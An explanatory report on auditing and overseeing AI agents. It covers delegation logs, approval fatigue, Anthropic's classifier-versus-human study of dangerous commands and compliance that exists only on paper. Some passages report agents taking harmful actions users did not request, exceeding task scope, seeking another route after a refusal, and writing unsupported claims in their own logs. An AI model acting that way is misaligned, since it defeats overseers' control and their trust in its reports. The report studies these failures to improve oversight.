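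Shared logins also hide a kind of fraud that security researchers call the confused deputy problem. A fraudster with no access to the company's systems emails an agent that has access and persuades it to change a supplier's bank details. The log then shows an authorised user making a permitted change. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which login an agent used and also whose authority it is exercising, for which task and within what limits. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that few documented deployments reliably let a company trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and allow it to be challenged afterwards.

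To log delegated authority, a company first gives the agent its own identity. The finance manager then signs a delegation that names the agent, the permitted actions, the limits and the expiry date, as in the last row of the table. Each later log entry cites that delegation. If the agent passes work to a second agent, it can hand over only part of its authority, for instance the right to read emails but not to pay anyone. An auditor can then trace any payment to the manager and check whether the delegation was still valid at the time.

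Standards for this are at an early stage, and none of the drafts described here is binding. According to a draft architecture at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events and don't consistently represent delegation, the user's intent or changes in authorisation. Zhao found that another IETF draft requires a log to include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a payment log could meet that minimum without an account number. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact request the agent sent after authorisation. If a clerk approved £800 and the agent sent £8,000, an auditor could compare the two.

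### A lawful log may not show that oversight was possible

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, July 2026) argues that a company can satisfy a duty to keep logs and still have no evidence of human oversight. Under the EU AI Act, a plain list of events may satisfy part of the logging duty in Article 12, but Article 14 raises different questions, such as whether a person was able to intervene. Janssen holds that a record can be used to answer such a question only if it links its entries to the relevant legal category (here, an intervention by an overseer) and contains the relation on which the answer depends (here, that the overseer had authority over the action while there was still time to use it).

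The Act's high-risk duties don't cover the invoice agent, but its disputed payment is a fair test of the argument. The event log records a match at 9.02, an approval at 11.40 and a payment at noon. From the log alone, an auditor can't tell whether the clerk had nearly three hours to stop the payment, or whether the invoice reached her at 11.39 on a screen with no way to reject it. The decision record shows that the clerk could reject or hold the payment, and that it would have waited for as long as she liked.

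A person was therefore able to intervene, but the oversight was still bad because the screen hid the one fact that mattered. Janssen allows for this by presenting the two features as necessary but not sufficient. Zhao similarly argues that a log of confirmations is not evidence that overseers can understand a system's limits or stay aware of automation bias, both of which Article 14 requires.

Besides reading the log, auditors can look up the clerk's permissions, interview her manager and ask the vendor for a picture of the screen. This somewhat weakens the argument, and Janssen doesn't insist on any particular format for the record. But vendors change their software often, and a year later the old screen and permissions may be gone unless somebody kept them. To test how much auditors lose by having only the plain log, Janssen had designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would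 judge the same cases from different kinds of record, but had not yet run it.

### Who reads 300,000 entries?

If the agent writes 30 entries per invoice, a month's log has 300,000 entries, and the financial controller would need 83 hours to read it at one second per entry. She won't read it all, so in practice people open the log after something has gone wrong. Structured fields then make the relevant entries easier to find. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on structured fields returned just the relevant one.

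Software can also apply the company's rules to every entry. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a policy engine, separate from the agent, that examines each proposed action together with everything the agent has done so far and estimates the probability that the action would break a rule. The engine needs the history because reading an email, updating a supplier's account and paying a matched invoice can each be permitted even when the sequence looks like fraud. A rule that held any payment within ten days of an account change until somebody had phoned the supplier would have stopped our £8,000 payment, even though the clerk saw a green tick. The engine can log each verdict with the rule and its version, so an auditor can also see what the company checked.

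Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one of the steps such an engine can require, because a large number of agents would generate more requests than people could properly review. Kainan and Hershman check later, after the work is finished but before it takes effect, and block the work if the record is missing. Simple rules compare fields to see, for instance, whether a model is on the approved list. Rules in ordinary language need another model to read the log, and that model makes its own mistakes. Both papers describe designs and report no results from real use.

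An engine can enforce only written rules, using facts recorded in the log. It can confirm that the reviewer field contains a name, but our clerk would pass that check with a nine-second review. Automated checks handle volume well, but they provide little evidence of the quality of a person's review.

### The agent's account of itself

A log can also include the agent's own explanation. Ours might have written, "I confirmed the new bank details with the supplier." This shows only that the model produced the sentence. Evidence of the confirmation would be a phone record or a message from the supplier's known address. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because it varies between models and versions and partly for privacy. Kainan and Hershman include it. The reasoning might well help an investigator decide where to look, as long as the log marks it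 as the agent's own words.

Readers are poor at distinguishing an agent's own claims from independent evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to identify which evidence in coding agents' records rested on something other than the agent's words. The models overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. When one of them was asked to say what happened in the 14 records containing an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's report every time. People did no better at spotting careful alterations in a different set of records, where majorities of three human readers flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies. If a company has one model summarise another's log for the controller, the summary could easily present an unsupported claim as a finding.

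### Cheap logs and expensive approvers

Logging will probably outlast approval, mostly because it is so cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per entry, so our 300,000 entries would take up about 154 megabytes a month, not counting the invoices themselves. Publishing the summary codes on a low-cost blockchain would add about $7, based on their estimate of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Two minutes of human review per invoice costs roughly two salaries. Another reason logging would last is that vendors would keep logs for their own engineers.

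The event log is the easiest part to keep, but it records the least about people. If the company stopped using approvers, the log would be just as long, but the fields for the screen and the reviewer would be empty. The only authorisation left would be the finance manager's general permission to the agent. An outsider could reconstruct in great detail what the agent did but would learn almost nothing about whether anyone could have stopped it.

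People would still have some control because they set the agent's rules, such as letting it pay up to £5,000 or making it wait ten days after a change of account. A buyer who gives up approval steps should therefore insist on a full decision record for every change to those rules, including who asked for the change, who agreed to it and what they knew about the payments it would allow.

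## Whether human approvers catch errors

The clerk who released £8,000 to a fraudster opened the item nine seconds before she approved it. A good audit trail can show this, but an approval step is worth having only if approvers stop bad payments that would otherwise go out. Researchers have run several experiments on how people review the work of AI systems, including agents. The results are discouraging for people who approve items in large numbers, and more mixed for experts doing their own jobs.

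### Why attention falls

Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. A clerk who approves every invoice without looking is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If she checks each one for two minutes, she spends about 33 hours for every fraud she might find. She also has to ring suppliers and close accounts, and her manager will notice late payments much sooner than careful checking.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even when they are looking for them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues ran a laboratory version of baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises related research showing that people who monitor machines detect fewer problems as problems become rarer and the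 shift gets longer, and check less as the machine becomes more reliable. A company that improves its agent may therefore make its human reviewer less effective.

Automation bias can mislead even experienced reviewers, including when errors are common. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

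Agents can also make so many requests that approvers tire of reviewing them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests for permission, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt might name a script without showing what it would do, so even an alert reviewer couldn't judge the request.

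Reviewers also judge their own vigilance poorly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects but remained highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the problem or misread evidence of it. A company therefore learns little by asking its clerks whether they review invoices carefully.

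### One dangerous command per session

The largest direct test of an approval step comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. As they worked, the agent asked permission for its commands in the usual way. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

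Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers blocked the command about 17 per cent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Even fresh reviewers approved about five in six dangerous commands, which is arguably more worrying than the decline.

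Anthropic's figures from real use also support this. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users' settings are stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point used the mode that skips prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off.

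Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own modes, and another AI model graded the harm, so the comparison can't show that the classifier caused the difference.

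### What people added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that people blocked only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that people approved. So having a person approve whatever the classifier allows would probably block few additional commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
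| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and a thousand human reviewers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that imperfect human and AI checks together make a good one. It projects the gain by multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes that human and AI mistakes are unrelated. Under that assumption, people in Anthropic's study would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

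Doctors' errors also overlap with an AI's. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the doctors gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120. Most of this agreement came from cases that were difficult for both, not from automation bias. The doctors had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of the 93, and had changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 12.

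The invoice clerk, like a second agent, therefore adds most when she checks something the first agent did not check. If she calls the supplier on a number the company already had, she gets evidence that the first agent lacked.

### How far the result applies elsewhere

Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, and it published the result to support a decision it had already made. The testers also had little at stake. They were working in someone else's test environment, where even a command that deleted everything wouldn't destroy anything they cared about, so approving it may have been a sensible way to get on with the paid task. Developers protecting their own work might catch more errors, as might clerks releasing real money.

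Research on motivation gives this objection some support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four without it used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. But TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions with deliberately wrong hints from an AI. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the hints, and people became far more confident. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely weakened the effect. Lack of incentive probably explains part of Anthropic's 13.6 per cent, but probably not most of it.

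The choice of a clearly dangerous command may also have favoured the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work knows whether she meant it to delete anything. The testers lacked this knowledge because they had no projects of their own, so the overlap calculation may understate what people add in ordinary work. Anthropic advised against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended personal review of changes to such systems.

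Nobody seems to have independently replicated the tester study yet. The nearest comparison is a preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve or reject each action let through 40.3 per cent of these seven.

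That is far better than 13.6 per cent, and differences in study design may explain the gap. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds and participants had nothing to do except judge them, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command while trying to finish some coding. For its approvers to perform like Yan's participants, a company would have to give them a stream of actions in which errors are common and a job that consists mainly of finding them. But the bad actions also differed between the studies. Some of Yan's were merely presumptuous, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and 88 per cent of these participants approved.

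Studies of people at their real jobs are more encouraging. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts who handled live alerts with an AI companion that drafted their reports. Analysts who struck out its recommendation still kept a median of 94.2 per cent of the draft, compared with 97.2 per cent for those who accepted it. The share of text kept therefore doesn't show whether an analyst rubber-stamped the recommendation. Of 40 alerts that the companion marked as uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, although the study doesn't establish that every closure was correct.

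People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. An accounts department whose approvers behaved this way would pay suppliers late but lose less to fraud. Whether people trust a machine too much or too little evidently depends on the task, and the invoice clerk's task has most of the features that encourage too much trust.

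### Plans get more scrutiny than permissions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Apparently, the same users who click through dozens of commands do read plans and sometimes object to them.

The 39 per cent shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would find the bad ones. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design or has thought of something else she wants, and Anthropic hasn't reported an experiment with dangerous steps hidden in plans. There are still practical reasons for companies to move the approval step from the action to the plan. Plans are less frequent, they describe the work in terms the user cares about, and they arrive before anyone has waited an hour for the result.

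A plan can also omit the detail that matters. Our finance manager would probably notice if the agent proposed to hold 3,000 invoices instead of the usual 350, but she would not notice one altered bank account among 9,400 payments, because the plan doesn't mention it. An agent may also depart from its plan once it starts. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can respect every permission boundary and still exceed the scope of the task, and that they look for another route after a user refuses a request.

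It would probably be better for people to approve the plan and then, separately, the few actions they can't reverse. For the invoice agent, the plan could list the 12 suppliers whose bank details changed that month. The manager would approve the run as a whole, and a clerk would telephone those 12 before the agent could pay them. The other payments would go out without individual approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms moving in roughly this direction, with plan review, flags on irreversible actions and ways to redirect an agent midway. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Interruption is little use against a bank transfer that takes a second, though it suits a coding task that runs for an hour.

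### Fewer approvals and more time

The most popular remedy for fatigue is to ask reviewers for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Each routine request uses up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, so the second system may be less safe even though it has more actions reviewed. The paper supports this with modelling rather than a study of human reviewers. The share of dangerous actions that Anthropic's testers caught fell from 17 to 5 per cent, which is consistent with the paper's argument. But if fatigue alone caused that fall, a company that kept all its reviewers fresh would still catch only about one dangerous action in six.

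In Yan's study, people who saw fewer approval prompts were no better at catching errors. One group decided on all 18 actions, seven of which were out of bounds. In a second group, an AI model cleared eight of the safe actions, which left participants ten to decide on, including all seven out-of-bounds ones. They approved 46.1 per cent of the seven, slightly more than the first group did. A third group first wrote rules that set categories such as spending money or deleting things to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8 per cent of the out-of-bounds actions that reached them. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

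These sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, too little to cause much fatigue, so the study can't rule out that fewer prompts would help over a working day. It does suggest that prompts need to be better as well as fewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether the user could undo an action. For an invoice, the screen could replace the green tick with "new bank account, payment can't be recalled". Asking less often may also stop people from switching the prompts off, even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

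There is less evidence than one might expect for protected time, meaning hours in which a reviewer has no other work and no quota. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used an AI to help estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments, about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

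A long session also didn't stop analysts from deferring to an AI agent in another Anthropic experiment, from October. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 experienced analysts used the agent to evaluate a fictional farming programme and took a median of 65 minutes. The researchers had randomly assigned the agent a preference between two reasonable methods at each of four decisions, and the analysts followed that preference 86 per cent of the time. Those who had already stated the opposite preference switched in 60 per cent of cases. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both methods were defensible, and the agent had less influence on the final recommendation.

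A clerk needs enough time to make a phone call. At five minutes each, the month's 500 exceptions take about 42 hours, which one employee can manage alongside other duties. The time probably matters mainly because it allows a specific check. If no check is specified, she may spend the five minutes looking at the same misleading screen.

### Random re-review and planted errors

In random re-review, a second person checks some of the approved items. Approvers who know that a colleague may check their work have a reason to look harder. A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends sampling that bypasses the normal queue, so that reviewers can't predict which items will get extra scrutiny, but it bases this on reasoning rather than trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers weak support, noting that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors.

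Re-review is, however, an inefficient way to find rare errors. If 10 of the month's 10,000 invoices are fraudulent and the clerk catches one or two, eight or nine get through. A colleague who rechecks a random 5 per cent would find a missed fraud roughly once every two months, probably after the money had gone. Re-review works much better for common mistakes. If the agent books 3 per cent of invoices to the wrong account, the same sample will contain about 15 of them. The colleague should also start from the original documents, because seeing the agent's tick and the first clerk's approval gives them two reasons to agree.

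Planting false cases among the real ones makes errors less rare for the approver. Airports use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. In later experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets after these became rare again. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their main study, one AI user said that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking, but the researchers couldn't tell how long such an effect lasts. None of this evidence comes from a trial of planted errors in the approval of agents' actions, so it at most suggests that they would improve a clerk's performance.

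A company could certainly measure how many errors a clerk catches by using planted tests, as Anthropic's tester study did. It could change only what the clerk sees, so that missing a test wouldn't trigger a payment. If 100 invoices with altered bank accounts were spread over a month, she would see about five each working day, and at two minutes each they would take her less than four hours in total. If she rejected 14 of them, the company could be fairly sure that she catches between 8 and 22 per cent of that kind of error. The planted invoices would have to resemble real fraud and change regularly, or clerks would learn to recognise them. None of the laws and guidance covered so far clearly requires a company to measure this rate.

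## When organisations comply on paper only

Inspectors can't easily see how many bad payments a company's approvers stop, so they will usually ask for records of the approvals instead. The company that runs our invoice agent can supply 500 of these records a month for the exceptions alone, each with a clerk's name and a time. Approving those exceptions takes the clerk under an hour and a half if she spends ten seconds on each, or 42 hours if she checks them properly. An ordinary event log looks much the same either way.

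Paper compliance, where a company meets a requirement in form without changing what happens, arises mainly because approving an action takes less time than checking it. It can happen without anyone being dishonest. When a short-staffed manager gives the clerk less time to check, the approvals still arrive on schedule, and the next auditor finds them all in place.

### Why documents can satisfy everyone

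The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures help with the work. Parents and governments accept a school as a proper school because it hires certified teachers and follows an official curriculum, although hardly anyone inspects the lessons. When an official procedure would get in the way of the work, organisations keep it on paper and do the work differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Such organisations also tend to avoid close inspection, since it would expose the gap.

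Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how courts can come to accept compliance on paper. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work in the 1960s but was vague about what employers had to do to comply. Personnel departments responded with written policies, equal opportunity officers and complaint procedures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to these structures as signs of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them.

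"Effective" oversight under the EU AI Act could go through the same process. The official standard is unfinished, but vendors already sell approval buttons. A court deciding in 2029 whether an employer properly oversaw its AI hiring agent may well start from what other employers do.

Some of these structures do change outcomes, though. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 US workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for diversity saw the broadest gains in the share of women and black people in management. Training meant to reduce managers' bias was among the least effective measures, although an inspector who read only the policy file would have given credit for both.

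### Green's case against oversight rules

Human oversight rules might also do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a person keep discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his argument is mainly about approval steps.

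His first objection is that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, which fits the poor results of many reviewer experiments. His second, which follows from the first, is that these policies permit the use of error-prone algorithms without fixing them. For example, a rule might let a welfare office use such an algorithm as long as a caseworker makes the final decision. When the algorithm then cuts off someone's benefits by mistake, the office and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

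The clerk who released £8,000 to a fraudster is in much the same position. The vendor can say a person approved the payment, the company can say it had a control, and the clerk takes the blame for a misleading screen she didn't design.

The second objection is harder to prove than the first. To show that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, researchers would need to know which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human reviewer, and that is difficult to observe. Some agencies would surely have gone ahead without a reviewer. The first objection is also too sweeping, because experts with time and a specific check to carry out do better than people clearing a queue.

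Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would make it justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, show evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works, and win public approval. He doesn't want governments to drop oversight and let the algorithm decide. A private company has no voters to ask, but its board could demand the same evidence before accepting a clerk's approval as a control. For instance, the company could test the clerk with planted invoices for a month.

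### 10,000 affidavits a month

In many US states, a lender needs a court order to take a borrower's home. The lender can often win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. The person who signs must have personal knowledge of the facts and swear to them before a notary.

Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at the lender GMAC Mortgage, signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute in an eight-hour day. In June 2010 a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, questioned him under oath. Stephan said that he didn't check the documents attached to the affidavits he signed, and that he signed without the notary present. Courts had been ordering foreclosures based on such affidavits for years. A Florida court had penalised GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006, but the practice continued.

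After this and similar testimony, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large banks paused foreclosures. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

Most of the borrowers probably owed the money. Federal regulators reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were generally far behind on their payments. They also found a few foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy. A careful signer would have approved nearly everything, as a careful clerk approves nearly every invoice. Courts required the affidavits to catch the few wrongful foreclosures, which they failed to do. Once the practice was public, even the accurate affidavits were of little use as evidence.

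### 300,000 refusals in about 100 hours

Many US states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described how the insurer Cigna handled this in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could refuse them in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to refuse 50.

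Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of medical review, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to do so, which made appeals a weak check on the doctors.

Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine claims, didn't use AI, and couldn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. The last point is true, but the patient could still be left with the bill. Members of Congress asked the company for information, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a class action to proceed.

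Cigna's approval step had a qualified person and a recorded decision, so a law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. California's 2025 rule on medical necessity is better because it requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which is hard to do in 1.2 seconds. Someone still has to find out how short the reviews are, and in Cigna's case reporters did so from internal documents.

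### Hiring tools in New York City

Many employers in New York City may not have produced even the paperwork that Local Law 144 requires. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software beforehand.

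The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish this number but sets no minimum, so an employer can report 0.75 and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools, and each employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiter also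 glances at the CV can argue that its tool isn't covered. Nominal human involvement then exempts the employer from the audit, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave it largely to auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out certain historical data if it discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits made under the law while building software to help employers comply. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list data reliability and the range of demographic groups among the problems that other cities should address.

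Fines could exceed $500,000 a year, since they run from $500 to $1,500 per violation and each day of unlawful use counts separately. But the city relied mostly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two in the first two years. Applicants rarely know that software ranked them, let alone whether anyone audited it. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

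### Controls that outsiders test every year

Sarbanes-Oxley is the best counterexample to paper-only compliance. Its controls include many sign-offs, and companies have had over 20 years to turn them into a formality. But executives certify the controls, an outside auditor tests them every year at larger companies, and the PCAOB inspects a sample of the auditor's work.

In the first year of reporting under SOX 404, auditors reported ineffective controls at about one company in six. By 2010 the share was under 4 per cent. Companies had fixed many weaknesses, and Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found in 2008 that companies' accounts became more reliable when they did. But auditors and managers may also have become less willing to report problems. Sarah Rice and David Weber tested this in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012) by examining companies that later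 had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness at the time, and that share fell over the years.

Because small companies are exempt from the auditor's test, researchers can estimate what the test adds. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings by leaving undisclosed weaknesses unfixed. These figures come from statistical models, and exempt companies differ from larger ones in many other ways, but they suggest that managers find fewer problems when no outsider checks.

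Auditors also need checking. In 2010 the PCAOB inspected 309 audits of both accounts and controls, and found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on the controls in 46 of them (15 per cent). The share rose to 22 per cent the next year. One of the most common faults was weak testing of controls in which a manager reviews something, the type most similar to an approval step.

Inspection seems to have helped. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that after auditors were criticised for poor work on controls, they reported more control failures, especially at companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States and found that those open to PCAOB inspection reported more material weaknesses than those whose governments kept the inspectors out.

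Sarbanes-Oxley controls, unlike the affidavits, still find real problems after two decades, but they miss many. Honest sign-offs are among the hardest parts to maintain. The controls are also expensive, because each layer of checking needs another to check it.

### What the FCA asked for in October 2026

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addressed this problem in *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026. It drew on its supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and trials in its AI Lab. According to National Law Review, the FCA's examples of good practice include keeping human oversight meaningful "rather than treating it as a box-ticking exercise". Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) highlights the FCA's warning that human review doesn't automatically reduce risk and can give firms false comfort while a model's faults remain.

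According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA suggests that a firm that depends on people to stop poor outcomes should consider whether to change the model or the way it uses it. For example, if a clerk corrects the same ledger account 300 times a month, those corrections are evidence that someone should repair the agent.

The publication has 20 short case studies. These are some of the examples that National Law Review and The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describe:

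| Subject | Good practice | Poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | An independent ethics panel reviewed proposed uses | Firms added governance after launch, which left gaps in accountability |
| Customers' understanding | A firm tried its AI-refined replies to complaints on a sample of consumers first | Firms assumed that AI output was clear |
| Vulnerable customers | A chatbot used a live list of warning signs to flag people who might need a human adviser | Firms automated customer journeys without enough testing |
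| Suppliers | A firm designed its service so that it didn't depend on one provider | Firms accepted vendors' assurances without testing them |
| After launch | Firms kept monitoring and had clear routes for escalating problems | Firms didn't adapt their monitoring as systems changed |

The row on suppliers is directly relevant to companies that buy agents, since many UK financial firms rely on vendor assurance for their most important third-party systems. UK regulators have already punished a manager for a similar failing. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for TSB's 2018 move to a new computer system. After the move, many customers couldn't use their accounts.

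Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the FCA created no new requirements and that its examples are illustrative. It also reports a finding that firms using AI safely have clear definitions of when a person must step in, but the FCA doesn't prescribe a particular model of oversight. Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* reports that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, had asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight". Edelman's work suggests a risk in leaving such terms without clear definitions, because firms may settle their meaning by copying each other's procedures.

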